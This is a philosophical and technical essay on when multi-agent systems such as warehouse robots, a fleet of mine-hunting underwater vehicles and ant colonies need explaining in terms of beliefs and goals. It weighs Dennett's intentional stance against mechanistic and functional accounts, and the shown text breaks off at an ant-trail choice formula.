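# When multi-agent systems need to be explained in terms of beliefs and goals

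## Three ways to explain a system of agents

A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, such as an ant colony, a fleet of robots or a group of programs that exchange messages. People who build or study these systems often describe the agents as they describe each other, saying that one robot knows the path is blocked or that another wants to recharge. Philosophers call knowing and wanting "intentional states", meaning states that are about something, as a belief is about a blocked path. Beliefs, goals and intentions are the standard examples. "Intentional" is a technical term here and covers much more than doing things on purpose.

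An intentional description explains behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals. An engineer can often explain the same behaviour by tracing its causes through the parts of the system, or by stating what each part is for. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since at least the early 1970s about whether anyone needs the language of belief to explain a machine. Multi-agent systems make the question harder to dismiss, because their members do things that people ordinarily explain by belief and desire. They communicate, act on information that other members hold or leave behind, and in some systems give one another goals.

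### Two robots and a corridor

In a hypothetical warehouse, two robots, A and B, carry shelves to a packing station through a corridor with room for only one of them. Each robot sends a radio message when it enters the corridor and another when it leaves. One afternoon, B stops at a painted line at the corridor's entrance, waits twenty seconds, and drives on. Why does B stop?

A technician might answer that A's transmitter sent a pulse, and B's receiver wrote a 1 into a memory cell. As long as the cell holds a 1, B's control program cuts the power to the wheels whenever the floor sensor detects the line. Twenty seconds later, a second pulse reset the cell to 0, and the wheels turned again. This is a mechanistic explanation, which describes a system's parts, their states and the causal rules by which they interact.

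The engineer who designed the system would probably say instead that the memory cells and the messages together form a lock meant to keep the two robots from entering the corridor at once, and that B stopped because the lock was on. This is a functional explanation, which says what each part is for or does in the whole. It would still hold if the messages travelled by cable rather than radio.

A visitor who knows nothing about cells or locks would say that B wanted to reach the packing station, believed A was in the corridor, and waited for A to come out.

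All three answers explain the twenty seconds, and all three can also explain a failure. Suppose A's second message gets lost and B stands in front of an empty corridor for an hour. The technician finds a 1 in the memory cell, the engineer finds a lock that failed to release, and the visitor concludes that B has a false belief. With a machine this simple, the visitor's answer is little more than a paraphrase of the technician's.

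### Dennett's three stances

Much of the later discussion starts from *Intentional Systems* (1971), in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how a person might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, the predictor works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work for a chess computer in principle, but it would take far too much work, and people mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that nothing will happen because the machine isn't plugged in. From the design stance, the predictor ignores the physical details and assumes that each functional part will do its job. Dennett's examples of parts range from strategy-generators through multipliers and dividers to transistors and switches. From the intentional stance, the predictor asks what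 the most rational move would be, given the machine's goals, the rules of chess and the machine's information about the position. This assumes both that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so a weakness in the design can make the prediction wrong even when nothing has broken.

Dennett treated the choice among the stances as pragmatic. Someone playing against the computer will want the intentional stance, someone redesigning it the design stance, and someone repairing it the physical stance.

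Ten years later, *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) set out the intentional stance as a procedure. The predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, then does the same for its desires, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. As a working rule, the predictor attributes to the system all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing a false belief requires an explanation of how the system came to hold it, and that explanation consists mainly of true beliefs. B's false belief about the corridor fits the rule well, because an entry message did arrive and no exit message followed.

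The intentional stance produces intentional descriptions, and functional explanation closely matches the design stance. Mechanistic explanation matches the physical stance much more loosely. Hochstein (2012) says in *Minds, models and mechanisms* that a mechanistic model must identify the phenomenon, the parts, their organisation in space and time, and the activities by which they produce the phenomenon. In his example, one neuron signals to another by releasing molecules, which cross a gap and bind to receptors. This account stops at cells and molecules, just as the technician's account of B stops at a memory cell and a motor controller rather than going down to electrons.

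Dennett's design stance applies even to transistors, so a program listing can serve as either a mechanistic or a functional explanation. It is mechanistic if read as a set of rules about which state follows which, and functional if read for what the routines are meant to achieve. If the receiver corrodes, the functional account describes what B should have done. A mechanistic account that includes the corrosion also covers what B does now.

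The categories also overlap because mechanistic explanations can use intentional terms. Pöyhönen, a philosopher of science who examined the use of words like "believes" and "guesses" for parts of the brain, argues that such terms sometimes add nothing to a mechanistic explanation but can also help analyse the functions that the mechanism carries out. An engineer's use of "knows" in a report is therefore little evidence of which kind of explanation the report gives.

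"Message" is a harder case. The technician's account included radio messages, and Dennett pointed out that anyone who calls an event a signal, message or command takes out what he called a loan of intelligence, because the word presupposes a reader who can understand it. The theorist has to repay the loan by breaking the reader down into parts that need no understanding. This is easy in the warehouse, where the "reader" is a circuit that writes a 1. It may be much harder where agents exchange long and varied messages, and an account that looks mechanistic may succeed because it assumes a reader that nobody has analysed.

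### McCarthy's test and the light switch

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy called it legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person. He called it useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure or its past or future behaviour, or repair or improve it. He thought it was perhaps never logically required, even for humans. The ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure people know very incompletely.

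McCarthy also tried to say what makes one ascription better than another. Let $B(s,p)$ mean that the machine, when in state $s$, believes the sentence $p$. Many different predicates $B$ are compatible with the same machine, so he introduced a second-order predicate, $\beta(W,M,B)$, which asserts that $B$ is a good notion of belief for machine $M$ in world $W$. A good $B$ yields beliefs that are fairly consistent and include obvious consequences of one another. These beliefs change sensibly in response to observations and communications, and together with the ascribed goals they make the machine's behaviour look reasonably rational. A good $B$ also avoids ascribing unnecessary beliefs, which rules out ascribing any to stones. If $B_1$ ascribes only some of the beliefs that $B_2$ ascribes and accounts for the same outputs and changes of state, then $B_1$ is better.

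By this standard, the visitor in the warehouse ascribed too much. B's memory cell has two values, so two sentences are enough to describe its states, "the corridor is occupied" and "the corridor is free". Nothing in B corresponds to a belief about A in particular. One could also doubt that the cell's states are about corridors at all. Dennett made the same point about thermostats. The same device, connected to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are about temperature only because of where someone installed it. He then imagined giving the thermostat more ways to detect the cold and respond to it, such as sensing that occupants are shivering or buying fuel. With each addition, the device would suit fewer other settings, and it would become less arbitrary to say that its states are about this room's temperature, though he saw no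 sharp line in this progression.

McCarthy thought that belief talk brought only a modest benefit for a single thermostat. He used it at home, where several thermostats controlled a shared hot-water system. When the upstairs got too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. Neither thermostat was mistaken. Belief talk had suggested two possible causes, but a plumber found that the actual cause was a stuck valve.

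The standard example of belief talk that brings no benefit is Yoav Shoham's light switch, which Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings (1994) discuss in *Agents as Intentional Systems*. One can treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that is able to transmit current at will and does so exactly when it believes that we want it to. We tell it what we want by flicking it. Wooldridge and Jennings stress that this description is consistent and fits everything the switch does, and they cite formal work showing that even very simple automata can be consistently described this way. But in Shoham's words the description "does not buy us anything", since we already understand the mechanism well enough to describe it more simply.

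Consistency with the behaviour is therefore far too weak a test. Dennett made the same point with the lectern he was speaking from. One could say that it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but everyone already knew that and chose the belief and the desire to fit.

Wooldridge and Jennings infer that the more people know about a system, the less they need intentional explanations of it. But they add that even with a complete technical description of a computer, nobody would use it to explain why a menu appears after a mouse click, and that the intentional stance may be more appropriate in such cases. A complete circuit description is indeed hopeless here, but the functional explanation "clicking the icon runs the routine that opens the menu" is short, adequate and doesn't mention beliefs. The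 example rules out only the most detailed alternative to an intentional explanation, and it is easy to make the same mistake of overlooking the others with systems of many agents.

### What "required" can mean

A designer who claims that an agent architecture requires the intentional stance could mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that a description in terms of beliefs and goals is shorter, although the observer could use another description that predicts just as well. A stronger claim is that it is *practically indispensable*, meaning that no other description available to the observer predicts as well. The strongest is that it is *indispensable in principle*, meaning that any other description, however detailed, leaves out a real pattern.

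Whether beliefs and goals are practically indispensable to an explanation depends on what the observer has access to. The visitor to the warehouse can't see B's program and may have no better way to explain what B does. The technician has the source code and may not need to mention beliefs and goals.

McCarthy found reasons to ascribe beliefs to a program even when we have its complete listing. We usually cannot observe the program's state at a given moment. Simulating it together with its environment might be a billion times too slow, and no finite number of simulations yields a general statement about what the program does. He called these reasons epistemological, meaning that ascribing beliefs is a way of adapting to limits on what people can find out and compute. They support only the claim that ascribing beliefs is indispensable in practice, which agrees with his remark that mental terms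 are perhaps never logically required.

One of McCarthy's examples is a multi-agent system set in the Game of Life, a grid world invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off. An "off" cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, an "on" cell stays on if two or three are, and every other cell is off at the next step. Patterns in this grid can act as general-purpose computers. McCarthy imagined a population of such "Life robots", each fully knowing the rule and the initial state of its world. They could simulate their history, but only more slowly than it happens. No other method could predict all configurations faster than they unfold, because a robot could then predict its own next action and do something else. McCarthy concluded that a robot competing or cooperating with the others would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to them.

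He admitted that he had no idea how to prove this, and there is a gap in the reasoning. Because the robots cannot simulate one another, they need some shortcut, but a functional model of their neighbours is also a shortcut. The example does show that perfect knowledge of the physics would not be enough for a predictor that is inside the system and has to act in time.

### The super-scientist

Dennett took up an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians without our limits, to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They can follow the activity on Wall Street particle by particle and predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance, without needing to treat anyone as having beliefs. If intentional description were necessary only as a practical matter, then whether people have beliefs would seem to depend on how clever the observer is.

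Dennett found that intolerable and denied it. His 1971 paper had come closer to it, because it called a thing an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. He now argued that we are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective matter. Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. They have still missed a real pattern if they don't see that countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market.

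He also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband says he is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within the hour, with two people in it and a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among many other things, how the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. The Martian would not understand how the Earthling could make the prediction without these calculations.

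So an explanation in terms of beliefs can be indispensable in practice or in principle without being both. The Martian can predict behavior without attributing beliefs but, if Dennett is right, still misses something by leaving them out. The warehouse visitor may have no other way to predict B, even though an engineer's functional account may leave out nothing real.

The prediction contest is the weaker part of Dennett's case. A person can predict that a rock will reach the bottom of a smooth, steep slope without calculating its bounces, and a Martian who worked only by tracing particles would find that just as magical, yet nobody concludes that the rock has beliefs. The stockbroker argument is better, but it is an argument only against purely physical description. Dennett's own comparison is with an engine, which one has not understood until one sees that many different devices could be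 used in place of its spark plugs. That pattern is visible from the design stance. To show that intentional description is indispensable in principle, one has to show that the best functional account also misses something.

In the warehouse example, a functional account misses nothing. Whether B learns about the corridor by radio, by camera or from a worker's tablet, "the lock is on" covers the case. It would be different if what B learned could lead it to wait, take a detour, swap loads with A or warn a third robot, depending on its task and what else it had learned. An engineer could still give a functional account, but would have to explain how one state with a content combines with many goals to produce many actions. That account would no longer be obviously different from one in terms of belief.

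### Prediction without mechanism

Hochstein separates explaining from predicting, which this report has so far mostly treated as one job. In his view, intentional psychology is what philosophers of science call a phenomenological model, which describes and predicts a phenomenon without breaking it down into parts and operations. Such models are common in science. An engineer who wants to know how water will flow through a pipe treats the water as a continuous fluid, because a model of its molecules, though indispensable for studying diffusion, works less well for this purpose. Hochstein claims that intentional psychology likewise predicts things that mechanistic models cannot. It works from assumptions about rationality, so it doesn't need quantities that nobody knows how to measure. It also concerns how a whole system behaves across many situations, and a description of the parts often reveals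 little about that.

Explanations in terms of beliefs and goals are less informative. If a dog barks at a moving shadow because it takes the shadow for an animal, we can say what it would have done had it recognised the shadow, but not how the mistake came about or when such mistakes would stop. Dennett had already drawn part of this conclusion, that the success of an intentional prediction neither confirms nor refutes any particular account of the system's design.

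Even so, answers about what would have happened otherwise are useful, and they offer a way to test an intentional description. Dennett imagined a mouse trained to take four steps and press a bar with its nose. If the bar were moved an inch further away, the mouse should poke at empty air if it had learned a sequence of movements, but take a fifth step if it was after the food. This is a thought experiment, but most people would expect the fifth step. The warehouse robot would do badly on a similar test. If a fallen crate lay in plain view in the corridor, an agent that wanted to reach the packing station and knew about the crate would look for another way round. B would drive into the crate because it had received no message.

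Hochstein's case is strongest as a claim about practical indispensability. He allows, for the sake of argument, that a completed mechanistic model might replace the intentional one in principle, but replies that scientists seldom give up a useful model for an unwieldy one. His examples also suggest a third option that is neither mechanistic nor intentional, since the model of water as a fluid contains no beliefs, and he counts statistical and dynamical models as phenomenological too. For the flow of a thousand robots across a warehouse floor, an equation for traffic density might well be a better explanation than either the source code or an account of what the robots want. Hochstein is also writing about brains, whose workings nobody can yet read off in full. Some artificial agents run on programs that their designers can read line by line, and for those agents a mechanistic explanation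 is a much stronger alternative.

### Questions for each case

Four questions follow from all this, and they apply to any system of agents.

1. What behaviour needs explaining? A single robot's stop, the traffic over a whole day and the decision of a group (if, as some philosophers hold, a group can itself be an agent) may call for different kinds of explanation.
2. What is the best mechanistic or functional rival? A description of the circuits is usually too easy to beat. The rival that matters is the one a competent engineer or biologist would actually use, including statistical models of the whole.
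3. What does intentional description add? It may add nothing, as with the light switch. If it adds something, it may be brevity, predictions that the observer could not otherwise make, or a pattern that every rival leaves out.
4. Which feature of the system makes the difference? The candidates are communication, shared information (what one agent holds or leaves behind and others use) and goal delegation, where one agent hands another an outcome to bring about and leaves the means to it. One can take the feature away, in thought or in an experiment, and see whether the rival catches up.

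## A fleet of underwater vehicles that report to one another

From the mid-2000s, engineers at the University of Idaho worked with philosophers to build a fleet of small unmanned submarines that search for mines together. In *Intentional State-Ascription in Multi-Agent Systems*, Horn, Hallin and colleagues (2013) use this fleet to argue that the architecture of multi-agent systems makes it necessary to take the intentional stance towards them. They consider the fleet fairly typical, so they expect their conclusions about it to apply to many other systems.

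### The vehicles and their language

The US Navy wanted to search areas of 30 by 30 kilometres for mines within a week, which was too much for one vehicle. The Idaho vehicles therefore travel in formation and must coordinate under water, where radio hardly works and sound carries little data. Each vehicle has an acoustic modem. According to Cuff and Wall's *Support Platform and Communications to Manage Cooperative AUV Operations*, the vehicle uses it both to exchange messages and to work out its position from buoys at the surface.

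The vehicles communicate in AUVish, a language that Rajala, O'Rourke and Edwards (2006) first developed in *AUVish* for computer simulations in which a formation replaces a lost vehicle. An AUVish message is 13 bits long, which allows 8,192 different messages. During a mine search, it gives the sender's identity, its role in the fleet and its current task, such as swimming in formation or inspecting a "mine-like object" (anything that might be a mine). A vehicle can also request permission to broadcast a more detailed 32-byte message, such as one giving the object's location.

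Short messages are more likely than long ones to arrive without errors under water. If every bit has the same independent chance $p$ of arriving wrong, a message of $n$ bits contains at least one error with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For an illustrative $p = 0.001$, this is about 1.3 percent for 13 bits and 23 percent for 32 bytes. Gill, Arias and colleagues report in *Natural language-based correction method for autonomous underwater vehicle communications* (2013) that only 80 to 90 percent of the fleet's transmissions succeeded. If a vehicle broadcasts to four others at that rate, and losses are independent, all four receive the message only 41 to 66 percent of the time. So the vehicles will often hold different records of the same search.

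The researchers also gave the vehicles a way to reason about situations that have not arisen. They call it Language-Centered Intelligence, because it reuses the fleet's language and the logic for interpreting it. *Enabling autonomous underwater vehicles to reason hypothetically* (Hallin, Egbo and colleagues, 2009) applies it to the loss of a vehicle. A standard rule chooses the replacement in normal circumstances, and a higher-level "imagination" approach takes over in extraordinary ones. *Architecture and applications of Language-Centered Intelligence for unmanned underwater vehicles* (Hallin, Taheri and colleagues, 2011) describes three parts of the system. One is for looking ahead to inspections, and another is for replacing vehicles. The third, newly proposed in that paper, anticipates messages, so a vehicle that receives an incomplete message, or none, can substitute the one it expected.

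### Two claims about the fleet

Horn and colleagues first claim that the vehicles "can and in fact do" take the intentional stance towards one another and towards themselves, and they give three reasons.

The vehicles send each other messages about themselves and the surrounding sea. Each vehicle selects its messages according to what it encounters and changes its behaviour according to what it receives. Horn and colleagues think nobody can fully understand this without referring to what the messages represent. Because messages can be wrong or go missing, a receiver also has to distinguish the facts from what the sender believes.

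The second ground is hypothetical reasoning. A vehicle that works out what to do if a battery runs low must keep that scenario separate from what it takes to be true now. Otherwise it would have no principled reason to act on some of its information and not the rest. Horn and colleagues conclude that the vehicle must be attributing beliefs to itself.

Finally, each vehicle needs information that the others hold, and the mission depends on collecting it and keeping it up to date. This argument relies on Dennett's remark that people cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards others if they want to learn what those others know.

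Their second claim is that human observers can fully understand the vehicles only from the intentional stance. They argue by ruling out the other two stances. The physical stance fails because nobody could predict a mine search by working out the exchange of electrons in the circuit boards. The design stance "collapses" into the intentional stance because the designers set out to build agents with beliefs and goals, and solved the problems of each mission in those terms. Anyone who asks what the parts of the design are for will therefore end up with beliefs and goals again.

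### A lost report

A made-up incident helps to test both claims. Suppose that vehicles 1, 2 and 3 are searching side by side when vehicle 2 detects a mine-like object. It requests permission to send a long message, gets it, and broadcasts the location. Vehicle 1 receives the broadcast but vehicle 3 does not. Vehicle 3 is the closest to the object, and under the fleet's rules the closest vehicle inspects it, but vehicle 3 continues on its course. A little later, vehicle 2 repeats its report, and vehicle 3 turns round. (The real fleet used a more elaborate method than this rule. Rajala and Edwards's *Allocating AUVs for Mine Map Development in MCM* describes a scheduler that assigns vehicles to objects by fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth.)

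In terms of beliefs and goals, vehicle 3 wants to inspect any object it is responsible for, but doesn't believe there is one nearby. Vehicle 2 believes there is an object and expects vehicle 3 to deal with it. When vehicle 3 announces that it is still swimming in formation, vehicle 2 realises that vehicle 3 doesn't know about the object and tells it again.

For a functional account, suppose that each vehicle stores a map of the search area, on which every cell reads "no object" by default. A status message has fields for sender, role and task, and a location message has fields for sender and cell. Four rules connect them:

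1. When a location message arrives, or the vehicle's own sonar detects an object, change the entry for that cell to "object".
2. Assign each uninspected object on the map to the closest vehicle. If this is the closest vehicle, go and inspect.
3. After reporting an object, check the assigned vehicle's next status message. If its task field does not read "inspecting", send the location again.
4. If a status message fails to arrive, fill in the one that these rules predict.

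Vehicle 3 never received the location, so its map still has the default entry and rule 2 triggers no action. Its next status message reads "swimming in formation", which triggers rule 3 in vehicle 2. The second broadcast changes the entry on vehicle 3's map, and vehicle 3 turns round. The two accounts predict the same events in the same order.

The belief and functional accounts also agree if vehicle 3 detects the object with its own sonar and inspects it without having received a report. Vehicle 3 forms the same belief and changes the same entry on its map whether it learns of the object from sonar or from a report. As with the warehouse lock, Dennett's stockbroker argument gives the belief account no advantage over the functional one.

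The predictions no longer match if vehicle 3's status message is lost as well. Rule 4 fills in "inspecting", so vehicle 2 sends nothing and the object goes uninspected until a later status message gets through. Beliefs and goals alone don't determine whether a rational agent in vehicle 2's position would assume that all was well, or remember how often messages fail and repeat the report to be safe.

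Or suppose vehicle 3 received the report but has a jammed rudder. A rational agent in vehicle 2's position would give up after a few repetitions and ask vehicle 1 to go instead. Under the four rules, vehicle 2 repeats the location as long as vehicle 3 keeps sending the wrong status. A designer could add a fifth rule for this case, and the two accounts would agree again until the next unforeseen problem.

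The example favors the functional account in one respect, because that account draws on the vehicles' actual rules and can hardly do worse than the belief account. Someone on the support ship who sees only the vehicles' tracks and a log of their messages is in the same position as the warehouse visitor. That person may have nothing better than the belief account, though it isn't the only way to understand the fleet.

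Horn and colleagues are right that the explanation has to mention what the messages and records represent. The map entry "object" is about a place on the seabed, and a reader has to know that to understand rule 2. But a paper chart also represents mines, and nobody needs the intentional stance to read it. The stance adds the assumption that the vehicle will do whatever is rational given its records, and that assumption fails in the case of the jammed rudder.

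If communication were perfect, every vehicle would have the same map at every moment, and a single map would be enough to describe the whole fleet's information. Without any communication, the three vehicles would be searching separately. Describing what each vehicle knows is most useful between these extremes, when the channel is unreliable and only some reports arrive.

### What a vehicle has to represent about the others

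The first claim requires the vehicles themselves to attribute beliefs, not just an observer who finds it natural to speak of them. In the lost-report example, vehicle 2 compares the task field it expected with the one it received, but it stores nothing about what vehicle 3 takes to be on the seabed. To attribute a false belief to vehicle 3, it would need two entries for the same cell, "object" for itself and "no object" for vehicle 3, and would have to use the second to predict vehicle 3's movements. A programmer could easily add this, but vehicles can exchange reports and correct errors without it. Some languages for software agents define messages by the sender's beliefs, but AUVish needs only identities, roles and tasks.

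The argument from hypothetical reasoning has a similar gap. A chess program examines thousands of positions that are not on the board, and it keeps them separate from the actual position by storing them in a different part of memory. To move a piece on the real board, it does not need another record stating that it believes one position and supposes the others. A vehicle that plans for a low battery does not need such a record either.

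Message anticipation offers better evidence. *Message anticipation applied to collaborating unmanned underwater vehicles* (Hallin, Horn and colleagues, 2011) proposes a module that would run the fleet's own language and behavioural logic hypothetically to predict what another vehicle is about to send. Gill and colleagues explain that this is possible because all the vehicles share that language and logic. If vehicle 2 ran the shared rules on exactly the information that vehicle 3 had received, it would predict, because vehicle 3 had missed the report, that vehicle 3 was still swimming in formation. This comes close to attributing a belief to vehicle 3.

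But the prediction relies on the vehicles having the same program, whether or not that program is rational. If a bug in the program made vehicles turn the wrong way, vehicle 2 would correctly predict that vehicle 3 would turn the wrong way. A predictor who treated vehicle 3 as a rational agent would get this wrong. So by Dennett's definitions, a vehicle that predicts another by running their shared program is closer to the design stance than to the intentional stance.

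Some forms of anticipation need only a few recent messages. In *Anticipation Strategies based on Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Communication between Two Groups*, Marulanda (2013) simulated five underwater vehicles that had to arrive at a meeting point together with a ship. The vehicles adjusted their speed according to the ship's messages, each of which consisted of five values. When messages became infrequent, small neural networks or a set of fuzzy rules used the last few to fill the gaps. In one test, the ship travelled at 0.8 of its correct speed and the vehicles received one message in every six time steps. Ship and vehicles met about 42 metres from the target point without anticipation, and about 14 metres from it with one of the networks. Across all the ship's behaviours, three of the five models corrected more than 93 percent of the error on average, even when messages were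 least frequent.

The networks in this experiment took in 10 or 25 numbers and put out five. They predicted a partner's next message well enough to keep the mission on course, without representing the partner's beliefs or goals. So even when a vehicle has a strong interest in the information another holds, which was the third ground, extrapolation can be enough.

The philosopher Kristin Andrews objected to this line of reasoning long before the Idaho paper. Psychologists distinguish creatures that have beliefs from creatures that can also attribute beliefs to others. They call this second ability a "theory of mind", and researchers have worked hard to look for it in animals. In *Our understanding of other minds*, Andrews (2000) argues that Dennett's theory makes this distinction all but meaningless. If the intentional stance is the best way to predict intentional behaviour, then any intentional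 system that interacts with another would need to take that stance, and so would have a theory of mind. Vervet monkeys and chess-playing computers would therefore have one.

Andrews treats the conclusion as a reason to reject the premise. She thinks people predict behaviour in several ways, including one she calls the inductive stance, and only some of them involve attributing beliefs. Her later *Reading people or reading minds* again separates the broad capacity to predict and coordinate with others from the narrower ability to attribute beliefs and similar states to them. The networks that extrapolate from a few recent messages fit her alternative well.

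Horn and colleagues in effect accept the conclusion that Andrews found unacceptable. They point out that a system can have beliefs without being aware of them, as bees presumably do when they pass on the location of pollen. This answers a critic who thinks the vehicles would need to be self-conscious, but it doesn't answer Andrews. Andrews questions whether the vehicles represent one another's beliefs at all, consciously or not, and interaction is too common to be evidence that they do.

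### Whether the designers' vocabulary binds an observer

The collapse argument infers what an observer needs from how the designers thought. Two laboratories could independently write the same program for the same vehicles, with one team thinking throughout in terms of beliefs and goals and the other in terms of map entries, message fields and timers. The two fleets would behave identically at sea. If the collapse argument were sound, an observer would need the intentional stance for the first fleet but not for the second, although no observation could tell them apart.

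Knowing how the designers thought may still help explain why the program stores other vehicles' reports separately, or help a newcomer guess what a routine is for. But the designers chose to describe the vehicles in terms of beliefs and goals, and other engineers have designed flotillas around simple reactions instead.

The laboratory's own engineers had also found good reason to keep the stances apart. In *Identifying Error in AUV Communication* (2006), Coleman, Merrill and colleagues explained how to diagnose failures in the fleet's communication. Citing Dennett, they sorted causes into three levels, intentional, software and hardware, and recommended checking them in that order. If a vehicle's memory is incorrect because it missed a message, they place the failure at the intentional level, and the leading vehicle should correct the memory in its next broadcast. If faulty logic keeps making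 the memory incorrect, the failure is at the software level and somebody has to change the program. A broken sensor is a failure at the hardware level.

This procedure would make little sense if the design stance were no different from the intentional stance. An engineer could not tell a vehicle that lacks a piece of information from one that will mishandle that information whenever it arrives, so the leader would keep broadcasting corrections to a vehicle that needed new code.

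Coleman and colleagues also give the best argument in the Idaho papers for talking about beliefs, which is that it saves effort. They compare starting with the hardware to performing surgery whenever a person has a health problem. A message can repair a fault at the intentional level, and sending one takes far less effort than any other repair during a mission. They put "beliefs" in quotation marks, and "out-of-date records" would work just as well for this purpose.

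To decide which failures mattered most, they rated each from 1 to 5 for frequency, severity and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the ratings. The failure in which a vehicle sent a wrong message because of an incorrect memory scored 100 out of a possible 125, since the resulting gap in the search could hide a mine. Describing the vehicles at the intentional level helped them find this fault, but their first remedy was a data structure, a map kept by each vehicle of the cells that the search had missed. This lowered the score to 60.

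Horn and colleagues themselves sometimes settle for a weaker claim. Towards the end of their paper, they say that the whole reason for ascribing beliefs is to predict behaviour accurately and economically, and they quote McCarthy's test, including his remark that such ascriptions are perhaps never logically required. The quotation supports the claim that belief talk is economical, and perhaps also the claim that some observers have nothing better, but not the claim that the architecture itself creates a need for belief talk.

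### Borrowed meanings and degrees of belief

Some philosophers would say the vehicles have no beliefs. Adams and Aizawa hold that cognition involves representations whose meaning does not derive from anyone else's. People at Idaho gave the vehicles the structure that lets them use AUVish, so one could argue that the vehicles' representations have only borrowed meaning, like the words in a printed timetable.

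Horn and colleagues give two replies. They first imagine a robot with a silicon unit that is a perfect functional model of a human brain, and ask how anyone could deny that it had beliefs without assuming the point at issue. Neither the material nor the existence of a designer can be the deciding factor. Their second reply is that the vehicles produce their own representations. At sea, a vehicle has to weigh its position, sensor readings, incoming messages and the time left in the mission, compare possible courses of action by several criteria, and choose one without human help.

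The silicon brain shows that something designed can have beliefs, but it leaves open whether a vehicle with a map and a few thousand possible messages resembles a brain in the ways that matter. The second reply conflates what a vehicle finds with what its messages mean. A vehicle determines without help that a certain cell contains an object, but its designers chose the pattern of 13 bits that means "inspecting a mine-like object". Whichever side is right, the accounts of the lost report stay the same, because an observer can use a vehicle's records to predict what it will do whether or not their meaning comes from the designers.

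The other part of their answer is that being a believer is a matter of degree, which has nothing to do with how confident the believer is. They picture a scale with microbes and sea slugs near the bottom, insects a little higher, then lizards, birds and mammals, and humans at the top. Any line between believers and non-believers would be arbitrary, as with Dennett's ever more elaborate thermostat. A system's place on the scale depends on how many kinds of information it is sensitive to, whether it can represent situations that are not actual, and how wide a range of actions it can respond with. They count the vehicles, and the fleet as a whole, as real believers to a proportionally lower degree.

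This view is sensible, but it weakens the thesis it is meant to complete. A system is low on the scale if it has few kinds of information and few possible responses, and these features also keep its list of rules short, which makes the functional account easy to use. If belief comes in degrees, the need for intentional description should too. There is almost no need for it with the warehouse robot, which has a single memory cell. There is somewhat more with an Idaho vehicle, because the same map entry can affect its route, its reports and its contingency plans, but an engineer can still write down how the entry affects each of them.

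### Inferring intentions from scant messages

AUVish vehicles announce their current tasks. In 2025, engineers working on a different fleet published a method for underwater vehicles to infer one another's intentions when announcements are late or missing. They based it on the belief-desire-intention framework, which designs agents around what they believe, what they want and what they have committed to doing. A vehicle's beliefs are its information about the target and the other vehicles, and its desire is to locate the target. Its intention is to prioritize maintaining communication, reaching its assigned position or improving its detection of the target.

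Each vehicle chooses its own priority at regular intervals, using a table of fuzzy rules that all the vehicles share. The inputs include the distance to its assigned position, the share of messages that get through and the current detection error. A vehicle could work out the others' priorities by applying the same table to their data if messages arrived promptly, but some of these values change quickly and are out of date on arrival. The engineers therefore trained a neural network to infer the priority from slower-changing values, such as distances, directions and the average detection error. The vehicle then uses the inferred priorities to estimate where the others will be and to plan its own path.

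The engineers tested the method in simulation with nine vehicles, a moving target and a communication range of one kilometre. The network assigned the right priority in 95.8 percent of cases, compared with 95.0 percent for a simpler network. With good communication, the vehicles completed the search in 3,140.5 seconds, compared with 4,219 seconds for an earlier method that did not infer intentions. In a second scenario with sparse connections, the earlier method failed because the group broke apart. With the new method, the vehicles finished, but took 15,340.5 seconds.

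This supports the first claim of Horn and colleagues more strongly than anything in AUVish does. Each vehicle represents something about the others that no message has stated, and uses it to predict what they will do. But the "intention" is one of three labels, recalculated from a fixed table in every cycle, so it has little of the commitment that ordinarily distinguishes an intention from a passing inclination. The training labels came from the engineers' own model of the vehicles' behaviour, and the network's accuracy measures how well it recovers those labels.

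The engineers compared their method with one that made no predictions about neighbouring vehicles, so the shorter search times show that such predictions help, but not whether using intentions to make them helps. A more informative comparison would be with a network trained to predict each neighbour's next position directly, without first labelling its intention.

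## Ant trails and robot swarms

In many ant species, workers lay a chemical called pheromone on the ground as they walk between the nest and food, and other ants tend to follow the paths where it is strongest. An ant may respond to a mark long after the ant that left it has gone. The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who had watched termites build, introduced the word *stigmergy* for this kind of coordination in 1959. Theraulaz and Bonabeau write in *A Brief History of Stigmergy* that the idea explained an apparent paradox, that each insect works as if it were alone and yet the colony's activities appear coordinated. Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle (2006), in *Ant Colony Optimization*, define stigmergy as indirect, non-symbolic communication through the environment. Only insects that visit a spot can pick up the information others left there.

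In one well-studied situation, a single equation predicts what a foraging ant colony will do. This is true even though the ants communicate by laying pheromone trails, which serve as shared information. Communication and shared information are two of the features that might make it necessary to explain a system in terms of beliefs and goals.

### The double bridge

In 1990, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues connected a nest of Argentine ants to a food source with a bridge that split into two branches of equal length. At first the ants took both branches in similar numbers. Chance differences then left slightly more pheromone on one branch. This attracted more ants, which laid more pheromone, until almost the whole colony used that branch. Over repeated runs, the ants settled on each branch about half the time.

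The choice rule that came out of this work gives the probability that the next ant takes the left branch:

$$P_{\text{left}} = \frac{(k+L)^n}{(k+L)^n+(k+R)^n}$$

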